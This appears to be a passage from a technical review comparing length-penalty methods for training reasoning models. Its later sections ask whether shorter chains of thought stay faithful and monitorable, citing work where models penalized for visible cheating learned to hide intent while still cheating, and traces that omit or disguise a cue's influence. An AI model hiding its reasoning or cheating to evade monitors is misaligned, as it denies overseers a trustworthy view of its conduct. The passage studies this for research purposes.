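In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) attribute the side effects of length penalties to the optimizer. They used a simple penalty, zero reward for any output longer than 4,000 tokens, and changed how GRPO normalizes rewards, clips updates and selects problems. They trained the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on about 40,000 competition problems, with 16 rollouts per problem.

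DLER still subtracts the group's mean reward, but it then divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch of 512 problems instead of the group's. This reduces the extra weight that GRPO gives to rare successes. A lone success among 16 rollouts gets 1.9 times the advantage of a success in a group where half the rollouts succeed, instead of 3.9 times. The change matters under a tight cut-off if many problems have only one or two rollouts that finish before it.

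One experiment on the 7-billion-parameter model changed only the normalization. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling with GRPO, but with batch normalization it began to recover after about 100 steps and ended about 3 points higher. This is the cleanest evidence for the optimizer explanation, because the reward and data were the same and the output lengths were similar. But 3 points is about one AIME problem, and with 16 outputs per problem, the difference between two scores can have a standard error of up to 3.2 points. The divergence over many checkpoints is more convincing than the size of the gap.

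The theory behind this change is weaker than the experiment. Liu and colleagues argue that a cut-off raises the variance of the advantages, and that higher variance makes GRPO's advantages more biased. They measured a variance of 0.29 with a 16,000-token limit and 0.40 with a 4,000-token limit. A reward of 0 or 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, so these figures probably describe standardized advantages, whose average variance is the share of groups that contain both rewards. Liu and colleagues' proof also requires the average reciprocal of the standard deviation to grow with the standard deviation, but it shrinks.

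Liu and colleagues raised the upper clipping limit from the usual 0.2 to 0.28 and left the lower one at 0.2. The change matters for rare tokens, because with a limit of 0.2, training on a batch stops reinforcing a token that started at a probability of 1% once it reaches 1.2%. Only about 1% of tokens hit a clipping limit, but many of these are words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which begin a new line of reasoning. With the higher limit, the model's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens, stopped collapsing during training. Liu and colleagues report entropy and length for this comparison but no test accuracy, so the comparison doesn't show how much accuracy the new limit restored.

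The last change, dynamic sampling, discards every problem whose 16 rollouts all succeed or all fail, and draws new problems until the batch is full. At the start of training, all 16 rollouts failed on nearly half the problems, mostly by running over the limit. Later, all 16 succeeded on almost 40%. With dynamic sampling, outputs shortened quickly and then grew to use more of the limit, whereas without it they settled at about 2,000 tokens, well below the limit.

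Liu and colleagues argue that easy problems had dominated the batches and taught the model to be too brief. This explanation is doubtful for a plain cut-off, because a group with identical rewards contributes little or nothing to the update. The filter may instead help by filling each batch with informative problems. It also requires roughly twice as many rollouts per step early on, so the filtered run uses more compute than an unfiltered run with the same number of steps.

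The table shows the full recipe's results. Laser is another group's released model, trained with a reward for keeping correct answers under a target length.

| Model | MATH | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench | Mean tokens, five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 7B | 93.6% | 55.4% | 58.2% | 7,747 |
| Laser 7B | 93.5% | 55.2% | 57.9% | 3,209 |
| DLER 7B | 94.2% | 55.6% | 60.5% | 2,405 |
| Original 1.5B | 84.3% | 29.8% | 44.1% | 10,499 |
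| Laser 1.5B | 85.3% | 30.6% | 46.2% | 4,882 |
| DLER 1.5B | 87.0% | 34.4% | 48.3% | 2,466 |

DLER cut the smaller model's outputs by 77% and the larger model's by 69% without lowering accuracy on any of the five benchmarks. Much of the reduction on AIME came from failed attempts, where the 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning steps fell from 736 to 131, compared with a drop from 245 to 108 in correct answers.

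However, Liu and colleagues compared DLER with the model before training and did not report a run of the same recipe without the cut-off. Wang and colleagues raised the same 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy by 5 points by training for correctness alone, so DLER might have scored higher without length pressure.

The unchanged accuracy also applies only to single answers. With 16 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, the original 7-billion-parameter model solved 83.3% of the problems at least once, and the DLER version solved 75.2%. DLER needed 256 attempts to reach 83.3%. Because its outputs are short, those 256 attempts took 85 seconds per problem, less than the 93 seconds the original needed for one. DLER is therefore better for a user with a fixed amount of time, but it solves fewer problems than the original when both get the same number of repeated attempts, despite its higher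 entropy.

A stronger model, Nemotron-8B, did lose some accuracy on single answers. Training it using DLER with a 6,000-token limit shortened its outputs by 54%, and its AIME 2024 score fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. Liu and colleagues attribute the loss to the public training data, which may be too easy for this model. They recovered the accuracy by keeping only the largest quarter of the weight changes, scaling these by 0.7 and adding them to the original weights. AIME outputs then grew by 30%, so part of the recovery may come from the longer outputs.

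### Comparing correct rollouts only with one another

DRPO and the method of Peng and colleagues both respond to the negative advantages that long correct rollouts can receive. DRPO gives every correct rollout a positive weight that depends only on the lengths of the correct rollouts in its group:

$$\omega_i=\frac{e^{-\ell_i/(\lambda C)}}{\mathrm{mean}_j\, e^{-\ell_j/(\lambda C)}},$$

where $C$ is the maximum length and $\lambda$ sets the strength, with smaller values favoring brevity more. If $C$ is 8,000 and $\lambda$ is 0.1, correct rollouts of 2,000, 2,500 and 4,000 tokens get weights of 1.85, 0.99 and 0.15.

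A correct rollout with a positive weight can still lose probability, because the probabilities of all outputs must add up to 1. If the group also contains wrong answers, every correct one can gain probability at their expense. In an all-correct group, a rollout with a below-average weight tends to lose probability to the shorter ones. DRPO therefore still discourages long correct answers on easy problems. However, the pressure depends on $\lambda$ and fades as the lengths become similar, which is not true of a penalty under GRPO.

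Li, Chen and colleagues compared DRPO with three earlier methods, which they retrained at three strengths each. They also ran every method without its length term. On the 7-billion-parameter distilled model, DRPO cut outputs from 3,053 tokens to 1,502 and lost 2.6% of its accuracy. Arora and Zanette's penalty with RLOO cut outputs from 2,975 tokens to 1,841 and lost 7.1%.

DRPO also replaces GRPO with DisCO, an optimizer that raises the likelihood of correct outputs and lowers that of wrong ones without clipping or dividing by the group's standard deviation. The published efficiency scores imply that the model reached about 73.3% with DisCO and 70.2% with RLOO before either method penalized length. With the penalties, it reached 71.4% and about 65.2%, respectively. So about half of the final 6-point gap comes from the optimizer, since it existed before the penalties.

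On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the optimizer seems to account for even more of the difference in accuracy. DRPO was 7 points more accurate than Arora and Zanette's penalty, but the two methods had similar efficiency scores (0.30 and 0.25) when each was compared with its own unpenalized run.

The results for ALP, another of the retrained methods, also point toward the optimizer. Li, Chen and colleagues tried coefficients no larger than $10^{-7}$ per token, so an output of 8,000 tokens could lose at most 0.0008 in reward. In a group of eight with at least one wrong answer, a correct rollout's reward is at least 0.125 above the mean before the penalty, so the penalty could not have made its advantage negative. Yet ALP shortened outputs and lowered accuracy. Its effect must have come mainly from groups whose answers were all right or all wrong, where GRPO's normalization cancels the coefficient.

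Peng and colleagues kept a standard optimizer, RLOO, and split the advantage into a part for accuracy and a part for length:

$$A_i=A_i^{\mathrm{acc}}-\beta\,q\left(s_i-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}s_j\right).$$

Here $s$ is Arora and Zanette's sigmoid length score, the sum is over the other correct rollouts, $n$ is the number of correct rollouts, and $q$ is the group's solve rate. Wrong rollouts get no length term. The formula fixes the length signal in two ways, by computing it only among correct rollouts and by weakening it on problems the model rarely solves.

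Computing the signal this way can still give a correct rollout a negative advantage. In the earlier group of three correct rollouts of 1,000 tokens, one correct rollout of 4,000 and one wrong one, with a linear penalty of 0.0001 per token, the long correct rollout had an advantage of −0.06 before division. Separating length from accuracy raises this to −0.025, and also multiplying the length part by the solve rate raises it to +0.02.

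Peng and colleagues removed each repair in turn on the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model. Each cell gives accuracy and mean tokens.

| Version | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO, no length term | 86.1%; 4,166 | 25.0%; 11,202 |
| Full method | 86.2%; 3,248 | 26.5%; 9,616 |
| Length compared across the whole group | 86.5%; 3,973 | 25.4%; 11,111 |
| No scaling by solve rate | 86.3%; 3,044 | 21.9%; 8,992 |

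Without the separation, accuracy was about as high as in the other versions, and outputs were almost as long as with no length term. The separation thus made the penalty more effective at shortening outputs but did not noticeably improve accuracy. Peng and colleagues explain this inconsistently. They first argue that including wrong answers exaggerates the penalty, then use the same effect to explain why the penalty was too weak.

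Scaling by the solve rate mattered more. Removing it lowered the AIME 2025 score by 4.6 points, although outputs became only 6% shorter. With 16 outputs per problem, the drop in score is at least 1.4 standard errors, not counting differences between training runs, which may be substantial. In a separate test of three penalty strengths, the best AIME 2025 score was 24.9%, below the 26.5% in the table.

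### Waiting for accuracy and allowing a margin

Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Shorten After You're Right*, suspect that length penalties often start too early and also penalize text that the model needs. When they applied the Kimi k1.5 penalty from the start of training on logic puzzles, output length collapsed and accuracy became unstable.

The "lazy" penalty applies only to correct rollouts that are more than a set margin (200 tokens on the logic task) longer than the shortest correct one in the group. It switches off whenever the batch's accuracy is more than 5 percentage points below its best so far. The penalty can still apply from the first step, since the first accuracy is by definition the best so far, and accuracy does not have to be rising. ACOER similarly ties the weight of its penalty to accuracy during training.

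Yuan and colleagues tested the penalty on logic puzzles and in three training setups for math. The math scores are averages over five benchmarks, and each cell gives the accuracy and mean token count at the end of training.

| Penalty | Logic puzzles | DeepScaleR | Open-Reasoner-Zero | SimpleRL-Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79%; 2,632 | 47.2%; 3,072 | 43.0%; 840 | 42.2%; 791 |
| Kimi k1.5, added after normal training | 82%; 763 | 46.8%; 1,678 | 43.3%; 621 | 42.8%; 601 |
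| ThinkPrune | 76%; 793 | 45.8%; 1,621 | 40.6%; 682 | 39.1%; 598 |
| Arora and Zanette | 68%; 843 | 35.5%; 1,537 | 37.8%; 655 | 32.2%; 532 |
| Lazy penalty | 93%; 535 | 48.0%; 1,700 | 42.9%; 670 | 43.9%; 620 |

On the logic puzzles, the lazy penalty produced the shortest and most accurate outputs, so its higher accuracy can't be due to shortening the outputs less. On math, Yuan and colleagues chose ThinkPrune's limit so that the final lengths would be similar, and the lazy penalty was still 2.2 to 4.9 points more accurate.

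When applied after normal training, the Kimi penalty did almost as well on math as the lazy penalty, even though it has no margin and also penalizes long wrong answers. Its scores ranged from 1.2 points below the lazy penalty's to 0.4 above, at similar lengths. Differences this small could easily be chance, because the AIME scores appear to come from one attempt per problem, and one problem moves the average by 0.7 points. Timing therefore seems to matter more on these tasks than having a margin or sparing wrong answers, although the delayed penalty also came with extra training.

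The logic experiments suggest that the margin matters. With no margin, outputs became shorter and accuracy fell, while margins of 100, 200 and 300 tokens all worked about equally well. Keeping the penalty on regardless of accuracy also made outputs shorter and less accurate. Because outputs got shorter in both tests, the accuracy losses could be due to stronger overall pressure to shorten outputs.

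### Penalizing some steps more than others

A penalty on the length of the whole output discourages a decisive step as much as a repeated check. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* tests whether this is the problem. Its method, SWAP, divides the trace into steps of about 350 tokens and measures how much each step raises the model's probability of the correct answer. If a correct rollout is longer than the median correct one in its group, SWAP converts the excess length into a penalty and puts most of it on the steps that raised this probability the least.

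The paper compares several ways of applying the penalty to the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model, again reported as accuracy and mean tokens.

| Penalty | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average, five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, progress reward only | 85.7%; 2,594 | 32.5%; 8,027 | 24.3%; 7,602 | 52.5%; 5,726 |
| On the whole output | 79.5%; 1,534 | 29.8%; 6,287 | 21.8%; 6,048 | 48.6%; 4,251 |
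| Same fixed amount for every step | 83.7%; 1,276 | 25.2%; 3,264 | 20.6%; 2,702 | 49.1%; 2,250 |
| Excess length, spread evenly over steps | 86.4%; 2,064 | 32.9%; 6,568 | 25.4%; 6,163 | 53.4%; 4,676 |
| Excess length, mostly on low-progress steps (SWAP) | 86.5%; 1,597 | 33.9%; 4,915 | 23.3%; 4,627 | 53.4%; 3,486 |

The fixed penalty per step hurt accuracy most on AIME 2024, where it scored 8.7 points below SWAP. But its outputs were also a third shorter than SWAP's, so this is not a fair test of uniform pressure. SWAP also lost accuracy sharply on AIME when a higher setting shortened its outputs further.

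The even spread is a better comparison because it penalizes the same excess length and differs from SWAP only in where the penalty falls. Its average accuracy was identical to SWAP's, so uniform pressure on the steps of a long rollout did not lower accuracy in this experiment. Directing the penalty at low-progress steps did improve efficiency, saving another 25% of the tokens.

On MATH-500, SWAP was 7 points more accurate than the version with a whole-output penalty, even though both used about the same number of tokens. The improvement could come from either the penalty or the normalization, because the versions differ in both. SWAP standardizes correctness and step rewards separately, while the whole-output version adds the length penalty to the final reward before GRPO standardizes it.

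Jiang and colleagues use entropy instead of progress to choose which tokens to penalize. In correct rollouts, they penalize only tokens that are among the most uncertain tenth and come after the point where the shortest correct rollout ended. On four math benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter distilled model's average accuracy rose from 74.1% to 75.2% while its outputs shrank by 47%. On four harder or non-mathematical tests, accuracy rose from 45.1% to 47.1% with 49% fewer tokens. As with DLER, these changes are measured against the model before training.

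To test whether entropy matters, they penalized the same number of randomly chosen tokens. MATH-500 accuracy fell from 91.7% to 88.5%, but outputs were also 18% shorter, which could explain some of the loss. In another test, they penalized all the selected tokens in a rollout equally, instead of penalizing later ones more. Accuracy fell to 90.0% even though outputs were 21% longer, so weaker compression can't explain why the full method did better. However, each version was trained only once.

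DLER protects uncertain tokens such as "wait", while Jiang and colleagues penalize them, but only after the rollout has passed the length of a shorter solution. The two methods are therefore compatible. Jiang and colleagues also use the same raised clipping limit as DLER.

### Baselines and replications

These papers did not treat all their baselines as carefully as their new methods. Liu and colleagues compared DLER with models that other groups had released, each trained with its own settings and often for a different target length. Jiang and colleagues tested released models under uniform conditions but didn't retrain them. Li, Chen and colleagues retrained three baselines, but they reported the most accurate of five checkpoints for each method and allowed at most 8,000 tokens during testing, a limit that favors short outputs on hard problems.

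Arora and Zanette's penalty gave very different results when another group used it as a baseline. Arora and Zanette's 7-billion-parameter model, trained with RLOO, lost only 1 point on MATH-500 at a coefficient of 0.1. Yuan and colleagues tried four coefficients and chose 0.1 for the DeepScaleR setup, where the model scored 57.8% with the penalty and 81.4% without it. That is close to what Li, Lou and colleagues measured with GRPO. If the DeepScaleR setup also divided by the group's standard deviation, the coefficient would have cancelled out, which would explain both the lower score and why tuning did not prevent it. Yuan and colleagues also describe their ThinkPrune baseline as a cosine-shaped reward, although Hou and colleagues used a hard limit.

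Independent replications are rare. Nohara and colleagues tried to reproduce Group Filtered Policy Optimization (GFPO), which filters rollouts by length instead of changing the reward, but could not get it to shorten outputs. They used a different training setup, so the original result may depend on details of its setup.

Nohara and colleagues got DRPO, ALP, and Arora and Zanette's penalty to work. They compared the three methods in matched training on the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model and found such similar relationships between length and accuracy that they continued with ALP alone. This is evidence against the claim that DRPO removes the main cause of accuracy loss, since a method that did so should have been more accurate than the other two at the same length.

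### Whether the two explanations conflict

Much of the disagreement over whether the penalty or the optimizer is at fault concerns the same problem. Under GRPO, the pressure toward brevity is strong in groups where every response is correct. The penalty makes the rewards in these groups differ, and the optimizer magnifies the differences, so changing either can help.

The next table shows this for four correct rollouts, using the published formulas. It gives the difference in training signal between the shortest and longest rollout, first for lengths of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, and then for lengths of 1,000, 1,001, 1,002 and 1,003. The methods use different scales, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

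| Method | Lengths 1,000 tokens apart | Lengths 1 token apart |
|---|---|---|
| Linear penalty with GRPO | 2.68 | 2.68 |
| DLER, 4,000-token cut-off | 0 | 0 |
| DRPO, $\lambda=0.1$, $C=8{,}000$ | 2.81 | 0.004 |
| Peng and colleagues, $\beta=0.2$ | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Lazy penalty with GRPO, 200-token margin | 2.68 | 0 |
| Jiang and colleagues, penalized token at the end of the output | 2.77 | 0.006 |

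DRPO, the lazy penalty and the entropy method keep a strong signal for large differences and almost remove it for trivial ones. The signal in Peng and colleagues' method does not fade, but its coefficient keeps it small. DLER has no signal in such a group. Methods of both kinds therefore reduce the same excess pressure on problems the model already solves.

Some effects can be attributed to the reward or the optimizer alone. Liu and colleagues changed the normalization but kept the reward fixed, so the improvement on AIME is evidence about the optimizer. The loss on AIME that Peng and colleagues found after removing the scaling by solve rate is evidence about the reward, since they kept RLOO throughout. The reward also determines which output is optimal. If the output with the highest reward is too short to be reliable, a better optimizer will find it more efficiently.

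Liu and colleagues go further and claim that the design of the penalty matters little once the optimizer is right. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model using their DLER recipe with each of four penalties: the cut-off, a cosine-shaped penalty, L1-Max and Laser. All four produced roughly the same trade-off between accuracy and length. The model trained with Laser and DLER also did better than the released Laser models, at a similar or shorter length. This supports the optimizer explanation, although the released models may differ in other training details.

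But the cut-off, L1-Max and Laser all stop rewarding further brevity below some length. None of the four is a fixed penalty per token, which would reward brevity at every length. The experiment therefore shows that the choice among fairly similar penalties matters little.

Some of DLER's results suggest that the penalty still matters. Liu and colleagues trained their 1.5-billion-parameter model for another 150 steps with a tighter limit of 2,000 tokens on problems it solved more than half the time. Outputs became 15% shorter, and average accuracy rose from 56.7% to 57.4%. A shift along a fixed trade-off between length and accuracy would not improve both, though the extra training may have helped. The released Laser model is another counterexample because it was trained without the DLER recipe, yet it stayed within half a point of the original 7-billion-parameter model on all five benchmarks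 with 59% fewer tokens.

The experiments by Nohara and colleagues also limit how much of the accuracy loss the optimizer can explain. They based their setup on DAPO, which already includes dynamic sampling and a higher clipping limit. They made only one update per batch, so clipping could not have affected the results. Accuracy still fell when they made the penalties strong enough.

A direct test would train the same model with GRPO and with the DLER recipe, with separate runs of each for a cut-off, a fixed penalty per token and no length term. Testing each penalty at several strengths would allow comparisons at equal response length. Each existing experiment covers part of this design but leaves out a combination needed to separate the optimizer's effect from the reward's.

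## Whether shorter reasoning still reveals what drove the answer

Developers read reasoning traces, or have a second model read them, to find out why a model gave an answer and to catch misbehavior such as cheating on a test. Accuracy and token counts don't measure how useful traces are for this. Reading a trace is most reliable when the trace is faithful, meaning that it shows what actually led the model to its answer.

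Some OpenAI researchers expect length penalties to make reasoning traces less useful for learning what drove the answer. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues argue that ordinary language could be more compact, so a model under pressure to be brief may drift toward a terser language of its own. It may also leave out anything it doesn't need for the right answer. Stating that it chose an option to please the user, for example, uses tokens and earns no reward. When the researchers tested existing models, longer traces were generally easier to monitor, but they mostly varied length through reasoning-effort settings, not through training with a penalty.

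A length penalty applies equally to every token, so it does not single out admissions of what drove the answer. A penalty on content can affect such admissions more directly. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) found that models penalized for signs of cheating in their reasoning traces learned to hide their intent and still cheated.

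### The hint test

Most of the evidence on length penalties comes from multiple-choice questions. The model first answers a question without help. It then gets the same question with a misleading hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D. If the model switches to D, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful trace should acknowledge it. Let $a_0$ be the answer without the hint, $a_1$ the answer with it, and $h$ the hinted option. The faithfulness score is

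$$P(\text{trace acknowledges the hint}\mid a_0\neq h,\ a_1=h).$$

The score excludes questions on which the model doesn't switch to the hinted option, because they give no evidence that the hint mattered. Each model's score is therefore based on a somewhat different set of questions.

Some switches to the hinted option happen by chance. In an example from Guan and colleagues, a model follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses among four options. It therefore picks the hinted option 85% of the time, and 5 of those 85 percentage points come from guesses. About 6% of its switches would then be unrelated to the hint, yet the test would count their traces as unfaithful for not mentioning it.

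### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

Arora and Zanette ran this test on their 7-billion-parameter models with 5,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many academic subjects. They counted a trace as faithful if it contained a term such as "Stanford" or "Professor".

| Model | Faithfulness score |
|---|---|
| Before length training | 62.2% |
| Penalty coefficient 0.05 | 58.3% |
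| Penalty coefficient 0.1 | 48.0% |
| Penalty coefficient 0.2 | 51.8% |
| Penalty coefficient 0.4 | 51.5% |
| Instruction-tuned model without long reasoning | 30.1% |

They concluded that more compression generally makes a model less faithful, although it remains much more faithful than a model that does not reason at length. The decline is not steady, since the second-weakest penalty has the lowest score. If each model switched its answer on 500 questions, the difference between two scores would have a standard error of about 3 points, so the order of the scores for the last three coefficients could easily be due to chance. The table also lacks a model trained on the same problems without a penalty, so some of the decline could come from the math training itself.

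Feron and a co-author found the opposite, using the same three models as in their refusal test, including Arora and Zanette's own. They had a language model judge each trace and count it as faithful only if it included a statement that the answer depended on the hint. A trace that mentions the professor's opinion, includes a plan to reason independently and then arrives at the professor's answer passes the keyword test but fails this one.

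Faithfulness rose in all three models by the stricter measure. In the two models that Feron and a co-author trained themselves, it rose with both the penalty coefficient and the number of training steps, so the math training alone is unlikely to explain the increase.

They repeated the earlier experiment with its original measure to check whether the choice of measure explained the disagreement. Their rates fell within the 95% confidence intervals for all but one of Arora and Zanette's models. The original figures for how often the traces mentioned the hint therefore seem sound.

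Matching those numbers required trying the hint at the start, middle and end of the prompt, because the rates differed considerably with its position. In their main experiments, Feron and a co-author put the hint in the middle, which is more common in earlier research and caused the most switches. The two conflicting results thus differ in hint placement as well as in measure. Applying both measures at every placement would show how much each difference contributes to the conflict.

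Both results can be true of the same model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 62 of 100 traces mention the hint before training and 20 acknowledge that the answer depends on it. After training, 52 mention it and 30 acknowledge that the answer depends on it. Mentions fall while acknowledged reliance rises, because the model less often mentions the hint only to dismiss it. Acknowledged reliance is the stricter measure and is closer to what faithfulness means, but a bare mention still helps someone monitoring the model by showing that it detected the hint.

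### Comparing traces of the same length

Across the models and checkpoints Feron and a co-author tested, faithfulness rose roughly in proportion to how much training had shortened the traces on MATH-500. One simple explanation is that shorter traces were more faithful to begin with. A model that writes more of them would then score higher even if its traces of any given length were no more faithful than before.

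They tested this on Qwen3-4B by sorting the traces from switched answers into bins by length. Let $w_b$ be the share of the original model's traces in bin $b$ and $f_b$ the share of those that are faithful, with $w'_b$ and $f'_b$ for the penalized model. The rise in the overall score splits into two parts:

$$\sum_b w'_b f'_b-\sum_b w_b f_b=\sum_b (w'_b-w_b)f_b+\sum_b w'_b(f'_b-f_b).$$

The first part is the rise that would occur if the model only changed how often it wrote traces of each length. The second is the rest of the rise, which comes from changes in faithfulness at a given length. An invented example with two bins shows the calculation.

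| Trace length | Original: share of traces | Original: faithful | Penalized: share of traces | Penalized: faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 20% | 60% | 70% | 78% |
| Long | 80% | 40% | 30% | 48% |
| All | 100% | 44% | 100% | 69% |

With the penalized model's lengths and the original model's rates, the score would be 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 54%. The shift toward short traces therefore accounts for 10 of the 25 points, and the other 15, or 60%, are excess. In the actual data, the excess was about 59% of the rise for the most strongly penalized checkpoint, so sampling shorter traces can explain at most part of the increase.

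The exact share depends on how it is calculated. In the example, keeping the original lengths and changing only the rates gives 0.2 × 78% + 0.8 × 48% = 54%, so changed rates would account for 10 points, or 40%. The two calculations differ because the rates rose more in the short bin, where the penalized model has most of its traces.

Traces of equal length may also come from questions of different difficulty. The original model might typically use 500 tokens on an easy question, and the penalized model might use 500 on a hard one. If models acknowledge using hints more often on hard questions, the penalized model would score higher on faithfulness at that length even if its behavior on each question hadn't changed in this respect. Comparing the models only on questions where both switched answers would remove much of this problem.

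Feron and a co-author looked for a cause of the excess but did not find one. They searched the model's activations for a direction that corresponds to faithfulness. The direction they found helped classify new traces, but they abandoned it because they could use it only to make traces more faithful, not less.

They also counted how often traces contained the word "wait", a sign that the model is reconsidering. In a model trained without a penalty, traces that used the word more were more often faithful than other traces of the same length. The penalized model also used it more often in its short traces than the original model did in equally short ones. They speculate that a model wavering between the correct option and the hinted one may cite the hint to decide between them, but they found no further evidence for this.

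### Asking the model afterwards

The judge's verdict depends on what the model wrote before answering. As a second test, Feron and a co-author showed each model its own trace and asked whether the hint had been significant in its decision. They also asked whether it could confirm that it had not relied on the hint, so that a habit of answering yes would not raise the score. A model scored 1 if it said it had relied on the hint both times, and 0.5 if it said so once.

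When the trace had mentioned the hint, the penalized model was more likely than the original model to report using it when asked. This was also true when both models were given the original model's traces, so more explicit traces can't fully explain the difference. Training had also changed how the model answered the question about the hint.

However, a model that attributes its answers to the hint more often is not necessarily more accurate about what influenced them. The paired questions control for a bias toward yes or no, but a model that attributed every answer to the hint would get a perfect score. Asking the same questions about answers that the hint did not change would reveal this tendency.

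In preliminary tests described in OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), follow-up questions made models easier to monitor, especially at low reasoning effort. Most of the benefit required reading the new reasoning that the questions prompted, because the models disclosed less in their replies to the user. If a length penalty removes information from a trace, a developer might recover some of it by asking follow-up questions, without making every trace longer.

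### Tests with three kinds of penalty

In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters with ThinkPrune, L1-Exact and the Kimi k1.5 penalty. They instructed each L1 model to think for 512, 1,000 or 3,000 tokens. A separate language model, the monitor, then read only the traces and judged whether an added cue had influenced each answer.

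The score they use comes from Guan and colleagues and allows for cases where the model would have picked the hinted option anyway. In the earlier example, the model picks that option 25% of the time without the hint and 85% with it, so the hint must account for at least 60/85, or 71%, of the hinted answers. The monitor gets full credit for detection if it flags at least that share. The score, which runs from 0 to 1, multiplies this credit by a measure of how well the monitor avoids false alarms.

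In one test, the models received information about the user's preferences and then gave advice. No trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version, although some traces were 70% shorter. Even the shortest traces typically began by summarizing the user's views and relating the answer to them.

The other test used 150 medical questions with a misleading cue, such as a claim that most colleagues favor a particular wrong option. Most trained models lost 0.1 or less, but all three L1 models lost more than 0.2 when given the 512-token instruction. Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62. Since the same trained model did better when told to think for longer, much of this loss comes from the tight budget during the test rather than a lasting change in the weights.

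The loss took two forms. In Qwen3-8B, the share of cued answers whose traces appeared to ignore the cue rose from 6% to 40%. In Qwen3-4B, traces mentioned the cue but presented it as agreeing with a medical argument, rather than as the reason for the answer, in 37% of cases, up from 11%. A keyword search would count those traces as faithful because they mention the cue.

These results conflict less than they seem to with the rise that Feron and a co-author found. Faithfulness in Qwen3-4B peaked at a certain trace length, and the two warn that stronger compression might make traces shorter than that. The monitor's score also misses some improvements. In the 71% example, a monitor that flagged 75% of hinted answers before training and 95% afterward would get full credit for detection both times.

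Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tested whether a trace helps an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. A predictor model saw a question and the model's answer, then guessed the model's answer to a related question, such as one about a patient with a higher genetic risk of diabetes. It did this with and without the original trace. If its accuracy is $a_{\text{no}}$ without the trace and $a_{\text{cot}}$ with it, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the trace provides:

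$$\frac{a_{\text{cot}}-a_{\text{no}}}{1-a_{\text{no}}}.$$

| Model | Original | ThinkPrune | Kimi k1.5 penalty | L1, 512 tokens | L1, 1,000 tokens | L1, 3,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.8% | 29.6% | 33.1% | 30.6% | 26.4% | 25.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 32.7% | 29.0% | 23.0% | 24.6% | 24.3% | 26.4% |
| Olmo3-7B | 38.4% | 38.5% | 29.7% | 21.5% | 21.3% | 20.3% |

The score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 cases, but trace length doesn't explain the drops well. For two of the models, L1 scored lowest with its largest budget. The Kimi penalty raised Qwen3-8B's score while shortening its traces by 65%.

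The change in score correlated much more strongly with the model's consistency (0.87) than with length (0.46). A model that answers the same question differently each time is hard to predict, even if its trace accurately reports what drove each answer. On diabetes questions, the original Olmo model based its answers almost entirely on glucose levels and named glucose as the deciding factor in its traces. With L1 and a 1,000-token budget, the model still named glucose, but its answers no longer reliably followed glucose levels, and the score fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

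Both tests compare the trained models with the models before training, so neither separates the effect of the length penalty from other effects of training on math. Two earlier experiments that Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite also gave conflicting results. MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found that a word-count penalty had no consistent effect on monitoring, while Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) found that a length penalty made monitoring harder in toy tasks.

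For models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, then, an outside influence usually remains visible in the trace after moderate shortening, but very tight budgets can hide it. However, a model can acknowledge a hint in one sentence, while revealing a hidden aim over a long task may take much more text. In the refactoring test described earlier, the trace gave no sign that the model would leave out code. Lewis-Lim and colleagues considered testing tasks in which an agent secretly pursues a second goal, but even 32-billion-parameter models could not complete them reliably enough to evaluate.

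## Reports from developers of released models

Most of the experiments above used models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, but some developers have applied length penalties to models with up to about a trillion. Their reports show which problems appear at that scale and how developers respond. The reports seldom establish causes, because developers usually change the data, the reward and the length limit together. Developers also choose which failures to publish, so their reports can't show how often penalties do harm.

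### Adding the penalty late

Moonshot AI added its length penalty because Kimi k1.5's responses grew much longer during reinforcement learning. The longer responses were more accurate but required more computation, and *Kimi k1.5* (2025) says that people often dislike overthinking. In preliminary experiments, the penalty sometimes slowed the early phase of training, so the team first trained without a penalty and then applied a constant one. They call this a gradual warm-up, although they describe a single switch. They give no measurements of the slowdown, so the controlled tests by Yuan and colleagues are better evidence that the timing of the penalty matters.

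When every answer in a group is correct, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation cancels the length penalty's weight, so a smaller weight does not weaken the penalty. Moonshot's optimizer omits this division. The Kimi penalty may therefore have done less harm in Moonshot's own training than in experiments that combine it with GRPO.

Moonshot also removed problems whose answers a model could guess. It excluded multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, along with any problem that a model answered correctly without reasoning within eight attempts. Moonshot did this to avoid rewarding right answers reached by wrong reasoning. The filter also removes the problems on which a length penalty would most reward guessing.

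To make a short-output version, Moonshot took a model that had finished normal training, applied the length penalty and sharply lowered the maximum output length. This version scored 60.8% on AIME 2024 with an average of 3,272 tokens, while the long-output model scored 77.5%. On MATH-500 the gap was only 1.6 points (94.6% against 96.2%). The larger loss on the harder test matches the controlled experiments, but the two models differ in more than the penalty. Moonshot found that this approach used tokens more efficiently than either averaging the weights of a long-output and a short-output model or training on the shortest correct responses.

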